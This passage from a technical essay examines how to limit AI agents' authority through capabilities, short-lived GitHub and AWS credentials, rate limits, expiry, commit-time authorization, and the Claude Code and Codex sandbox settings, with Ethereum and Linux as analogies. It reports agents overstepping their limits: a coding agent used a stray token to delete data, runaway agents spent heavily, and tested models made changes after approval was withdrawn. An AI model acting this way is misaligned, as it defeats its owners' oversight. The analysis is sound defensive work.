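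| Signal a lower-priority thread | 138 → 144 (4%) | 136 → 136 (0%) |
| Switch to a higher-priority thread | 1,910 → 2,778 (45%) | 1,512 → 2,100 (38%) |

They describe requests and replies as taking a few percent longer on both machines, which understates the 21% increase on ARM. They expect the large increase in switching time to matter little, because seL4 avoids calling the scheduler when programs exchange requests. A test with the Redis database supports this expectation, as throughput only fell from 138.7 to 138.5 thousand operations a second, but it ran only on the Intel machine.

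They also ran a Linux system at high priority beside a less urgent network service. When Linux's budget was between 1 and 9 ms in every 10 ms, the longest delay in the network service matched the budget. When Linux got all 10 ms, priority alone did not protect the service, and it missed its deadlines.

For AI agents, the added processing time would be negligible. The largest increase, 868 cycles on a 1 GHz processor, is less than a millionth of a second. The added complexity matters more, because the new code enlarged the kernel by about 2,000 lines, or 14%, and researchers had not finished verifying it in 2018. seL4's undated tutorial, *MCS Extensions*, still describes the verification as under way.

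### Revocation and confinement

Critics have long argued that an owner can't revoke a capability or stop its holder from passing it on. Miller and colleagues quote a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell that calls revocation "infeasible" in capability systems. They also quote Paul Karger's 1988 thesis, which finds these systems fundamentally unable to solve the confinement problem of keeping a program from passing rights or secrets outside a set boundary.

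Miller and colleagues accept that nobody can remove a capability from its holder, but show how to make it useless. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a file. She creates a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the file, and gives Bob a capability for the forwarder. To end his access, she stops the forwarder. If Bob has shared his capability with Ted, Ted loses access too. David Redell described the method in 1974. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* explains that supposed proofs that access cannot be revoked were based only on who holds which rights, and left out what a program in the middle can do.

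This works only if Alice plans ahead, because she can't revoke a direct capability she has already given to Bob. She also can't recover what he has already read. For AI agents, the proxy that holds the real credentials in Malhotra's design could act as the forwarder, and switching it off would end the agent's access at once.

The argument about confinement is based on an example that Earl Boebert published in 1984. Bob has secret clearance, so he may read low-security files but must not write to them, in case he leaks secrets. Alice, who has low clearance, holds a capability to write to a low-security file and stores that capability in the file. When Bob reads the file, he obtains the capability and can then copy secrets into the file.

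Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only on systems that don't distinguish capabilities from data. KeyKOS does distinguish them, so Bob can be allowed to read the file's data but not to take capabilities out of it. More generally, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already has a capability to reach him. KeyKOS used this to build sealed compartments for programs that handled secrets, and Karger himself acknowledged that it achieved confinement.

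The reply doesn't apply to capabilities that are just strings of characters, which include the tokens, signed or unsigned, that agents present to online services. An agent that can read its token and send a message can give the token to anybody. At PocketOS, the coding agent found a token in an unrelated file, which shows how easily such strings end up in the wrong place.

Jerry Leichter, quoted by Frantz (2015) in a mailing-list thread named after the paper, complained that the paper's rebuttal lets capability systems add new features to answer criticism but doesn't allow access lists the same freedom. Frantz answered that the paper adds no new features, because systems from the 1970s already worked this way. In the same thread, Gutmann (2015) objected that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions don't necessarily work in practice. KeyKOS is a fair answer to his objection on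 confinement, since it ran real applications. But one commercial system is weak evidence that most programmers and administrators would use capabilities correctly.

### Capsicum's compromise

Capabilities did catch on in some specialised systems. *FlaRe*, a paper on sharing processor time, describes them as the de facto standard in modern kernels for high-integrity embedded systems. General-purpose systems have far more existing software to support, and most of it is written to open files by name. Frantz uses Java as an example. To turn it into a capability system, its maintainers would have to remove the standard classes that open files and network connections, and then pass each program the access it needs when it starts. Programs that rely on those classes would stop working.

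Watson, Anderson and colleagues therefore added capabilities to Unix without replacing the existing system. Their *Capsicum* (2010), planned for the FreeBSD operating system, builds on file descriptors, the references that Unix gives a program when it opens a file. Miller and colleagues had already called these nearly equivalent to capabilities. Capsicum lets a program restrict what it can do with each descriptor and then enter "capability mode", in which it can no longer reach files by their system-wide names. Watson and colleagues adapted several FreeBSD utilities and the Chromium browser to use Capsicum, and other programs could run unchanged.

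Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. Part of that criticism applies to Capsicum, because a program keeps its ordinary rights until it enters capability mode. If Tymshare's compiler opened the customer's output file by name before entering capability mode, it would still overwrite BILL. To prevent that, the customer's command program would have to open the file with the customer's rights and pass the descriptor to the compiler.

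## Temporary credentials on GitHub and AWS

An operating system kernel can control where a capability goes, but anyone who sees a token for an online service can copy it. Services often reduce this risk by making tokens temporary. GitHub, where programmers store code and run automated jobs on it, creates a new token for every job. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage, issues credentials that last from fifteen minutes to twelve hours. Both companies let customers set what an agent can access separately from how long that access lasts. Throughput is different because agents with separate tokens can share a request limit.

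### GitHub's job token

GitHub Actions runs jobs, such as testing new code, from a workflow file in the project's repository. At the start of each job, GitHub creates a token called GITHUB_TOKEN that works only in that repository. Agents in GitHub's "agentic workflows" used to need a personal access token, a long-lived credential that somebody had to create and store. They can now use GITHUB_TOKEN instead, according to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026).

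The workflow file lists permissions for the whole workflow or for a single job. In one of GitHub's examples, a job that opens an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests) can read the code and write issues, but not change the code. An agent that sorts bug reports could work with the same two permissions. GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new organizations because it considered read and write access too permissive, though existing organizations kept their settings. GitHub (2026) added a separate permission for reading Dependabot alerts, which warn about vulnerable software components, so a job no longer needs a broader permission to see them.

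A job often includes "actions", ready-made steps that other people may have written. Any action can read the job's token, even if the workflow doesn't pass the token to it, so the token's permissions have to be safe for every step in the job. If an agent needs to publish a release but one of its steps runs a stranger's code, the agent's owner should split the work into two jobs with different permissions.

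The token expires when the job finishes, so a copy is useless afterward. GitHub's documentation for Enterprise Server, the version that companies install themselves, gives a six-hour limit for jobs on machines that GitHub hosts. On a company's own machines, a job can run for up to five days, but GitHub will refresh its token for only 24 hours. For longer jobs, GitHub suggests a personal access token or some other method, so the refresh limit can push customers back to a longer-lived credential.

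GitHub limits the job token to 1,000 REST API requests an hour per repository, or 15,000 for resources that belong to an Enterprise Cloud account, according to its *Rate limits for the REST API*. GraphQL, another interface to the same data, has a separate limit of 1,000 points an hour per repository, according to GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API*.

GitHub also blocks one kind of runaway loop, in which each workflow pushes code that starts another. If an agent pushes code with the job token, the push doesn't start a workflow. Two kinds of event that explicitly request a run are exempt, so a badly written workflow could still use them to restart itself.

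### AWS roles and session policies

On AWS, an administrator defines a role, which is a set of permissions that approved people and programs can take on for a while. AWS's *AssumeRole* documents the request that turns a role into temporary credentials. The caller can attach a session policy to narrow the role. If the role allows the operations in set R and the session policy allows those in set S, the credentials allow only

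R ∩ S,

the operations in both sets. Suppose the tidying agent's role lets it list, stop and delete test jobs, and the session policy allows listing test jobs and reading the customer database. The agent can then list test jobs and do nothing else. The database stays out of reach because the role never covered it. This is attenuation, and it means that one role can serve many tasks without giving each of them everything the role allows.

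AWS limits session policies to 2,048 characters, so they can't be very detailed. At about 60 characters per disk name, a policy could list around thirty disks. An agent that needs access to 200 particular disks would need a broader rule, such as one that covers every disk in the test project.

The caller sets the duration in the same request, as a separate value. It defaults to one hour and can range from fifteen minutes to the role's maximum, which the administrator sets between one and twelve hours. In role chaining, a program uses one role's credentials to assume another role. The new credentials last at most an hour, even if the second role normally allows twelve. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, this one-hour limit doesn't apply to applications that get their role from EC2, AWS's virtual machine service.

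AWS rejects requests for credentials that last longer than its limit. GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* describes automated coding jobs with timeouts of more than an hour that couldn't upload files, because the requested credentials exceeded the one-hour limit for chained roles. The fix caps the credentials at one hour, even if the job may run for two.

The AWS service that issues these credentials accepts 600 requests a second by default for each account in each Region (a geographic area). This limit covers requests for credentials and a few related operations, but not what an agent does with a credential afterward. If an agent obtains one credential and uses it to delete a thousand disks, only the request for the credential counts toward the limit.

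### How one agent uses up another's allowance

Suppose two agents work in the same GitHub repository, one sorting bug reports and the other preparing a release, each with its own job token. If a bug makes the first agent send 1,000 requests in ten minutes, GitHub will refuse the release agent's requests until their shared hourly allowance resets, which could take another fifty minutes. This would happen even if the release agent had made no earlier requests and its token and permissions were still valid.

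An app's requests on a user's behalf can also use up the limit on that user's personal access tokens. GitHub gives the example of an app with a limit of 15,000 requests an hour that makes 10,000 on a user's behalf. The user's tokens, which have a limit of 5,000, then stop working for the rest of the hour, although the app can still make 5,000 more requests.

On AWS, a shared pool can also cut an agent's lifetime short. The limit of 600 requests a second covers six operations combined, including AssumeRole and GetCallerIdentity, which returns the identity that a program's credentials belong to. An agent stuck in a loop of identity checks could use up the pool. Another agent whose credential was about to expire would then have trouble replacing it and might lose access in the middle of a task, even if its own limits were raised.

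AWS's *How do I resolve API throttling or "Rate exceeded" errors* explains that requests from the web console, the command line and applications all count toward an account's quota. An engineer investigating a runaway agent might therefore compete with the agent for the same quota. AWS advises programs to wait longer after each refusal, which helps if the runaway agent does this too. It also suggests spreading work across several accounts, since each has separate limits. New accounts are free, but somebody has to manage them. When a program in one account assumes a role in another, this counts only toward the caller's quota, so an agent can't exhaust the other account's quota this way.

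Because jobs in the same repository share a pool, an agent can't increase GitHub's hourly allowance by starting more of them. Giving each agent a smaller cap within the pool would keep this advantage. If four agents shared 1,000 requests an hour and each had a cap of 400, a runaway agent would leave 600 for the other three. Caps of 250 would guarantee every agent an equal share, but a busy agent couldn't use what the others left over. AgentCap, a design for capability tokens, puts a call budget in the token.

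GitHub's limits also protect its own service more than its customers' data. A secondary limit allows 900 points a minute for requests to a single endpoint, where most reads count as one point and most deletions as five. That allows 180 deletions a minute, which wouldn't have slowed Malhotra's cleanup agent, so a repository owner still needs a separate cap on deletions.

### Three purposes of expiry

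A company may use a token's expiry to end a task, to limit how long a thief can use a leaked token, or to make up for having no way to revoke the token. A single expiry time rarely suits all three purposes.

If expiry has to end the task, the token should last as long as the work takes. An eight-hour token gives an agent enough time for an eight-hour data migration and stops it if it is still running in the ninth hour. But anyone who copies the token in the first minute can use it for almost eight hours.

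Protection against leaks requires a much shorter expiry. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends never giving an agent a long-lived secret. He also points out that a short-lived token doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. An attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection doesn't need to steal its token.

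Expiry also has to replace revocation when a service checks tokens without contacting the issuer. The service verifies the issuer's signature and reads the permissions and expiry time from the token. This saves a request and works even when the issuer is offline, but a withdrawn right stays usable until the token expires. The remembered permission checks that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted have a similar weakness.

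GitHub (2026) began moving its job tokens to a signed, "stateless" format in April so that it could issue them faster under heavy load. Services can generally verify stateless tokens without checking the issuer's records, but GitHub may still check its own, and its notice doesn't explain how it will handle revocation.

Suppose the company chooses a five-minute expiry for its eight-hour migration, to protect against leaks and delayed revocation. The agent will need 8 × 60 / 5 = 96 credentials. The minimum expiry for assumed roles on AWS is fifteen minutes, which would still require 32 credentials, compared with eight at the one-hour default.

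Each renewal can also fail. If one in a thousand fails and the agent doesn't retry, the chance of at least one failure in the 95 renewals after the first credential is 1 − 0.999⁹⁵, or about 9%. With hourly credentials, there are seven renewals and the chance is about 0.7%. Retries reduce both figures, but they don't help if a runaway agent has filled the request pool.

The agent also needs something that entitles it to the next credential. This is often a refresh token, which serves only to obtain new access tokens and has to work throughout the eight hours. Thakker calls a refresh token in the agent's environment "a long-lived secret by another name". If it is stored with the five-minute token, a thief can copy both and keep getting new access tokens.

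When tokens renew automatically, expiry also no longer ends the task. The migration agent's token expires every five minutes, but if the agent gets stuck in a loop, it can keep renewing the token and run indefinitely.

### Separate times for the token, renewal and task

The company can avoid this conflict by setting three times separately. For the migration, it could choose:

1. A token expiry of five minutes, which limits the use of a stolen token and the delay after revocation.
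2. A right to renew that lasts two hours, after which an engineer must confirm that the agent is still needed.
3. A task deadline of 5 p.m., eight hours after the start, which no renewal can extend.

If the engineer cancels the migration at 2:00, the renewal service issues no more tokens. A token from 1:58 still works until 2:03 if services don't contact the issuer, and then the agent has no access. If nobody cancels, a token issued at time t expires at

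min(t + 5 minutes, 5 p.m.).

A token issued at 4:58 therefore lasts only two minutes. On AWS, the shortest credential lasts fifteen minutes, so one issued at 4:58 would remain valid until 5:13. To end access by 5:00, the renewal service would have to issue the last credential by 4:45.

An agent should not be able to renew its own credentials. A proxy like Malhotra's could renew them instead and attach short-lived tokens to the agent's requests. Thakker favors this arrangement. If the agent must hold a token itself, he suggests tying the token to the machine that requested it. He warns that a proxy that attaches credentials to any request becomes a confused deputy, so it still needs to check what each agent may do.

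Some services avoid storing a renewal secret. With workload identity federation, a job proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential. GitHub added this for agents that run on Claude, so their owners no longer have to store a long-lived Anthropic key in the repository (*Weekly Update*, 2026). An attacker who controls the running job may still be able to request credentials in its name, which is another reason for a fixed deadline.

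Thakker says that in the most expensive agent incident he has seen this year, agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. Short-lived tokens would have made little difference if the agents could keep renewing them. If they spent at a steady rate, an eight-hour deadline would have limited the total to about $111,000. A spending cap would probably have worked better, since the company could have set it far below that.

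GitHub's agentic workflows already use several separate limits. An example in GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* gives each job 60 minutes, ends the workflow after two hours and allows each user five runs an hour. By default, the run limit doesn't apply to users with write access or higher, so it restricts outsiders who might trigger an agent by opening issues, but not a colleague whose script starts the workflow repeatedly.

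Tying a credential to its task, as GitHub's job token and Cloudflare's Agent Access Model do, removes access sooner than a fixed deadline would when the work finishes early. The credential still needs a deadline in case the task never finishes.

### Authority at the moment of effect

Even with well-chosen expiry times, an agent can lose its authority between a check and the action that depends on it. Suppose an agent confirms at 4:50 that it may publish a release, the owner withdraws approval at 4:55, and the agent publishes at 4:57. If the publishing service checks only that the files haven't changed, it will accept the release. Customers may keep using it long after the approval was withdrawn and the agent's credentials expired.

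*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, the approval remained valid after a relevant change. For example, somebody could rewrite a script after an OpenClaw user had approved it, and the script would still run. In the other twelve, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, as when Cursor's approval window hid part of a command. Vendors have fixed the faults in all 17 advisories. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection can't show how common these faults are.

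Santos-Grueiro proposes "commit-time authorization", under which the service checks authority when it makes a change permanent. The service must find at least one complete justification for that exact change. The approval must still be in force, the facts behind it must still be true, and any earlier steps it depends on must be complete. The request must also match what the approval covers, and the branch of work it came from must not have been cancelled.

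One justification has to meet all the conditions by itself. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and a manager gives approval 4 for the new version but withdraws it. A service that checks the conditions separately finds a live approval (number 3) and an approval for the current version (number 4), and wrongly allows the change. No live approval covers version 8. If C is the set of justifications the agent presents, the rule is

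allow the change if and only if some J in C is valid,

where J must pass every check. An outdated approval does no harm if another complete one still applies.

Santos-Grueiro's implementation, CommitGate, first selects a valid justification. The service that stores the data then checks authority again in the same atomic step as the write, so nobody can withdraw the approval between the check and the write. If a different service manages approvals, that service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact change.

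The reservation again relies on expiry instead of revocation, so it can remain valid after the owner revokes the original approval. In a test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that was valid through tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the storage service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13. Immediate revocation would require either a reservation that the owner could cancel or coordination between the two services during the write.

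Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice lost authority by themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent got no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized change:

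| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused some of the requests. The results without a signal overstate the agents' carelessness, since they could have detected only 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools. But Sonnet still made unauthorized changes in 9 of those 14 cases and GPT in 8. The status tool helped GPT because GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet did so in only 12, and even a careful agent can't act on a withdrawal that comes after its last check.

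The storage service allowed no unauthorized changes when it enforced the rule, but this was certain in advance because the test's scoring used the same rule. A test of software publishing shows more about whether agents can continue after a refusal. In the 12 runs without a check on the approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet always published to production after the owner had withdrawn permission. In the 12 runs with the check, they never did, and in 11 of them they published to a separately approved staging site instead, as their instructions allowed.

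CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Refused work can add more overhead. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its write created a new version that made the other fifteen approvals obsolete. Very short reservations also blocked legitimate changes. With sixteen workers in one program, the typical delay between getting a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, so almost all 100-millisecond reservations expired before use. Giving each worker its own process cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and at least 95% of attempts then succeeded when the workers changed different records.

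The guarantee holds only if every protected change goes through the checking service and the policy lists every relevant fact. The paper on BSC-R, another 2026 design, reported 44.5% invalid changes for its own reimplementation of the approach. Santos-Grueiro answers that the reimplementation used a different policy and storage service. The figure is weak evidence against the original, but it suggests that results depend heavily on these choices.

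Checking permissions when an action takes effect can't correct a policy that grants too much access. Railway could have rechecked the PocketOS agent's token at the moment of deletion and still found that it allowed the action.

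## One control with two jobs: Ethereum's gas allowance and Linux's CAP_SYS_ADMIN

A company that uses one expiry time for several purposes can change it when the compromise stops working, but a setting is much harder to change once other people depend on it. Ethereum's developers had this problem in 2019, when they tried to correct the amount of gas charged for two operations. Lowering one charge would have exposed some contracts to theft, and raising the other stopped some contracts from accepting payments.

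### Gas and the 2,300 allowance

Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments in its currency, ether, and runs programs called smart contracts. Whoever starts a program pays for its work in gas, a charge for each operation. Developers try to match the prices to the processing time and memory that each operation uses. Swende (2019) explains in *EIP-1884* that if an operation is too cheap, an attacker can use it in bulk to slow down the network. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal (EIP) is a numbered proposal to change the network's rules.

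Ethereum has no straightforward way to pay a contract without also running some of the contract's code, so the payer must pass along some gas. In Solidity, a programming language for contracts, the commands transfer() and send() pass along exactly 2,300 gas. According to Solidity (2025), this used to be just enough for the receiver to read from storage, the contract's permanent memory, and record the payment in a log. Changing anything in storage cost at least 5,000 gas.

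The small allowance also prevented reentrancy, in which a contract calls back into another contract that is still in the middle of paying it. Suppose a savings contract holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to an attacker. It handles a withdrawal in three steps:

1. It looks up the customer's balance.
2. It sends the customer that amount.
3. It sets the balance to zero.

The attacker uses a contract to make the withdrawal. When the 10 ether arrive in step 2, the attacker's code runs and starts another withdrawal. The recorded balance is still 10, so the savings contract pays again. After ten rounds it is empty. The theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, used reentrancy.

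transfer() gives the receiver only 2,300 gas, which is too little for an attacker's code to call back and change storage. Consensys Diligence's *Stop Using Solidity's transfer() Now* (2019) recounts that security specialists usually recommended transfer() for this reason. The protection came from the small gas allowance, since Ethereum had no rule against a receiver changing storage during a payment.

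### Cheaper writes reopen the attack

If a program changes the same storage slot several times in one transaction, the network's computers need to save only the last value, so charging 5,000 gas for every change was too much. *EIP-1283* (Tang, 2018) proposed charging the full amount for the first change and 200 gas for each later change.

One purpose was to make reentrancy locks cheaper. A contract sets the lock when it starts a payment, refuses further calls while the lock is on, and clears it at the end. Setting and clearing a lock would cost 400 gas after refunds, down from 10,000. In the section on compatibility, Tang predicted that no gas costs would rise and that many contracts would use less gas. Tang was right about costs but overlooked the contracts that were safe only because writes were expensive.

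Developers had scheduled the change for 16 January 2019, as part of an upgrade called Constantinople. The day before, the security company ChainSecurity published an attack that the upgrade would make possible. ChainSecurity's *Constantinople enables new Reentrancy Attack* (2019) uses a contract that divides a deposit between two people. Suppose the attacker controls both recipients and deposits 10 ether:

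1. The attacker sets the split so that the first recipient gets 100%. Any further change to the split in this transaction now costs 200 gas.
2. The attacker requests the payout. The contract sets the recorded deposit to zero and sends 10 ether to the first recipient, along with 2,300 gas.
3. The first recipient is a contract. Its code calls back and changes the split to 0%, which gives everything to the second recipient.
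4. The payout continues with the new split and sends another 10 ether to the second recipient.

The attacker has put in 10 ether and taken out 20, with the extra 10 coming from other people's deposits. The callback uses 700 gas for the call and 200 for the write, plus small amounts for other operations, which fits within the 2,300 allowance. If the write had still required 5,000 gas, step 3 would have failed. The contract's programmer had sensibly cleared the deposit before paying, but the split could still change between the two payments.

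ChainSecurity reported the problem privately at 3:09 a.m. Pacific time, and by 12:08 p.m. Ethereum's developers and other participants had decided to postpone the upgrade. *Security Alert* (Jameson, 2019) announced the decision about 32 hours before the upgrade was due. Everyone running one of the network's computers had to install new software or change a setting within that time.

Researchers who scanned the blockchain found no vulnerable contracts, so the postponement may not have prevented any theft. But they couldn't finish checking in time, and a stolen deposit would have been hard to recover. The developers had to delay the price cut for everyone because they didn't know who relied on the old price.

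### Dearer reads block honest payments

Meanwhile, the gas charge for reading from storage had become too low. Each read took longer as Ethereum's stored data grew, so Swende proposed raising the charge from 200 to 800 gas. The increase made sense for protecting the network, but it left payment receivers with too little gas for things they had always done.

Dedaub's *Rising Gas Prices Are Threatening Our Security* describes NEXXO, a contract that sold digital tokens. Before accepting a payment, the contract read a start date, an end date and a flag showing whether the sale had stopped. The gas needed for these three reads rose from 600 to 2,400, so a payment sent with 2,300 gas would fail. Buyers could still pay by another method that passed along more gas. Dedaub's automated analysis found over 800 contracts that were highly likely to fail when sent a payment with 2,300 gas, and about 7,000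 that might fail in some circumstances, though many of those were false alarms.

Swende expected some contracts to stop working, but pointed out that Ethereum's developers had already raised the same gas costs once, which should have warned programmers against relying on them. This criticism is fair, but programmers who used transfer() were following the usual security advice, and many couldn't easily update contracts that were already running.

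The table gives the gas costs under the three sets of prices. The last column includes the repair described below.

| Operation | Before | EIP-1283 | EIP-1884 and EIP-2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a storage slot | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Look up an account's balance | 400 | 400 | 700 |
| First change to a slot that holds a value | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Further change to that slot in the same transaction | 5,000 | 200 | 800 |

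The allowance had to be large enough for honest receivers and too small for attackers. If L is what an honest receiver needs and W is the cost of the cheapest harmful callback, the allowance A has to satisfy

L ≤ A < W.

Under the old gas schedule, NEXXO needed about 600 gas for its reads and a harmful callback needed at least 5,700 (700 + 5,000), so an allowance of 2,300 covered the reads and blocked the callback. If writes used less gas and reads used more, the reads would need 2,400 (L) and the callback about 900 (W). Changing the allowance couldn't have solved the problem, because it would have had to be both at least 2,400 and below 900.

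### A separate rule for writing

*EIP-2200* (Tang, 2019) brought back the cheaper writes but added a condition. A write to storage fails if the program has 2,300 gas or less left, whatever the write costs. A program with 2,000 gas left therefore can't make a further change, even though the change costs only 800. Developers can now lower the price of writing without reopening the January attack. The condition didn't break older contracts, because writing had always required at least 5,000 gas.

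*EIP-1706*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, introduced the condition and also discussed several alternatives. Raising the price of further writes to at least 2,300 would have blocked the attack but lost much of the saving. A smaller allowance would have been almost useless to receivers. A new kind of call could have let the receiver write to the log but not change anything else. That would have been an actual permission, independent of gas, but its drawback, according to the proposal, was that Ethereum would have one more type of call to support.

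EIP-2200 separated the two jobs only partly. Ethereum still recognizes a simple payment by how little gas is left, and the receiver still has to do its work with 2,300 gas. *EIP-2929* then raised the gas needed for reading again, to 2,100 the first time a transaction reads a slot. That leaves the receiver 200 gas after one such read, and even the simplest log entry needs 375, so it will run out if it then logs the payment.

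The rule also covers only ordinary storage. ChainSecurity's *TSTORE Low Gas Reentrancy* (2023) warned about transient storage, a planned feature that Ethereum clears after each transaction. Writing to it would use only 100 gas and would not require a minimum amount of remaining gas. In one example, a contract holds customers' ether and lets them temporarily approve a withdrawal. The contract sends 10 ether to the approved person, whose code calls back and gets the approval reduced to zero. The contract then subtracts the current approval, now zero, from the customer's balance, so it still credits the customer with 10 ether. With ordinary storage, EIP-2200 would have blocked the callback. Contracts written before transient storage existed remained protected, but programmers who thought transfer() was always safe could write new ones with this fault.

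The Solidity team began warning programmers against transfer() and send() in December 2025 and plans to remove both. It recommends using the more general call() command instead, with either a reentrancy lock or code that updates its records before it pays. The team thinks a proper fix for simple payments has to come from Ethereum itself, for example through a PAY operation that would only move ether.

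Developers are still adjusting prices. In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation (2026) was testing another increase for storage. It offered a website where programmers could check their contracts, and it directly warned those most affected. It expected most contracts to be fine and most of the rest to need only a higher gas limit. This preparation makes an increase much safer, but it also shows how much work it takes to change a price that other people's programs depend on.

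### Linux's CAP_SYS_ADMIN

Linux divides the powers of root, the all-powerful administrator account, into separate privileges called capabilities. Each one lets a program perform certain kinds of operation, whereas a capability in KeyKOS or seL4 is a reference to a particular resource. One Linux capability, for instance, only lets a program set the system clock.

CAP_SYS_ADMIN is much broader. A backup program may need it to mount a disk (connect the disk's files to the system). But the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists dozens of other things the program could then do, such as renaming the computer or inserting characters into somebody else's terminal. The program could also exceed the limits on the number of open files and processes, so a privilege granted for access also removes two limits on resource use.

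Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, counted 1,167 places in Linux 3.2 where the code used one of these privileges. CAP_SYS_ADMIN accounted for 451 of them, or 39%, although Linux had 36 privileges. He attributes this to developers choosing privileges for new features without coordination and with little guidance. A developer who wasn't sure could pick CAP_SYS_ADMIN because system administrators would probably use the feature. Excluding device drivers and most processor-specific code, its share had grown from 16% in Linux 2.2 to 30% in 3.2. Kerrisk's 2019 update put its share across the whole kernel at just over 45% in Linux 5.2.

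Developers have created narrower privileges for some of CAP_SYS_ADMIN's powers. Linux 2.6.37, released before Kerrisk's first count, added CAP_SYSLOG for certain operations on the system log. Version 5.8 added CAP_PERFMON for performance monitoring and CAP_BPF for loading small programs into the kernel, and version 5.9 added CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE for saving and restarting running programs. An administrator can now give a monitoring tool CAP_PERFMON alone. However, CAP_SYS_ADMIN still covers monitoring because older programs depend on it, so programs that already had the broad privilege kept the same access.

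### Why an overloaded control gets stuck

Neither Ethereum's developers nor Linux's could freely change their control, because others had come to depend on what it happened to do. Ethereum's developers wanted accurate gas prices, but some contracts depended on writes staying expensive and others on reads staying cheap. Linux's developers could add narrower privileges, but removing the old powers from CAP_SYS_ADMIN would have broken programs.

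The same thing could easily happen with an AI agent's rate limit. Suppose a company's database team allows an agent 20 calls a minute because the database is slow. The security team then lets the agent delete records, assuming an engineer will notice a mistake within five minutes, after at most 100 deletions. A year later, the database team buys faster machines and raises the limit to 2,000. The same mistake can now delete 10,000 records in five minutes, although nobody has changed a security setting. A separate cap of 20 deletions a minute would keep the maximum at 100 and still let the agent read faster.

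A trust level that sets several limits can have the same problem. If the security team takes "tier 2" to mean that an agent can't reach production, nobody can safely add production access to tier 2, even for an agent that needs it. The company would have to create another tier or allow an exception.

### The cost of another control

Each separate control must also be set up correctly. Despite its faults, transfer() protected programmers who had never thought about reentrancy. A lock works only if the programmer puts it on every function that needs one, and Consensys Diligence notes that it also uses extra gas. Someone who replaces transfer() with call() and forgets the lock may be worse off than before, because call() normally passes along all available gas.

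Linux's developers have similar reasons not to create a privilege for every feature. Administrators would struggle to manage hundreds of them, so the manual tells developers to use an existing privilege other than CAP_SYS_ADMIN if possible, and otherwise to create one broad enough for related features. It says that CAP_SYS_PACCT, which covers a single operation, was probably a mistake.

Adding a new feature to an existing narrow privilege also carries a risk, because programs that already hold the privilege gain a new power when the administrator updates Linux. One reader of Kerrisk's article therefore preferred developers to put new features under CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which everybody already knew was dangerous.

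Another reader argued that splitting CAP_SYS_ADMIN achieves little if an attacker can use each piece to take over the whole machine. That is a strong objection when the danger is a deliberate attack. But a third reader used the privileges mainly to stop programs from doing things by accident, and for that purpose even a piece that an attacker could exploit is worth withholding. An agent that deletes the wrong records because of a broken filter isn't trying to get around its limits, so restricting its privileges could prevent the mistake even if the same restriction wouldn't stop an attacker.

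## Sandboxes and approvals in Claude Code and Codex

OpenAI has split one overloaded control in its coding agent, Codex, into two. Earlier versions had a single setting with three presets, called suggest, auto-edit and full-auto, according to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026). Codex now has a sandbox mode, which limits the files and network addresses its commands can reach, and an approval policy, which determines when it must ask before acting. Like Linux's developers, OpenAI kept the old control working for people who depended on it, so Codex still accepts the full-auto option in unattended runs but prints a warning.

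When a single setting controls both what an agent can do and when it must ask for approval, an agent that asks less usually gets to do more. With separate settings for access and approvals, a company can restrict an agent to reading files and have it never ask for approval. An auditing agent that runs overnight needs this combination because nobody is awake to answer its requests.

### The two settings in each product

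Anthropic's Claude Code similarly separates its sandbox from its permission modes. The table lists the main options in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Setting | Option | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code permission mode | Manual | Asks before most edits, commands and network access |
| | acceptEdits | Edits files in the project folder without asking |
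| | plan | Explores and proposes changes, but normally can't edit until the user approves the plan |
| | auto | A second model reviews actions in the user's place |
| | dontAsk | Refuses anything that would need a prompt, unless a rule already allows it |
| | bypassPermissions | Skips almost all prompts and checks |
| Claude Code sandbox | off | Commands have the user's own access |
| | on | Commands can write only to the project and a temporary folder, and new network addresses need approval |
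| Codex approval policy | untrusted | Asks before commands outside a trusted set |
| | on-request | Asks before going beyond the sandbox |
| | never | Never asks |
| Codex sandbox mode | read-only | Commands can read files but not change them |
| | workspace-write | Commands can write to the project and temporary folders, with the network off |
| | danger-full-access | No file or network limits |

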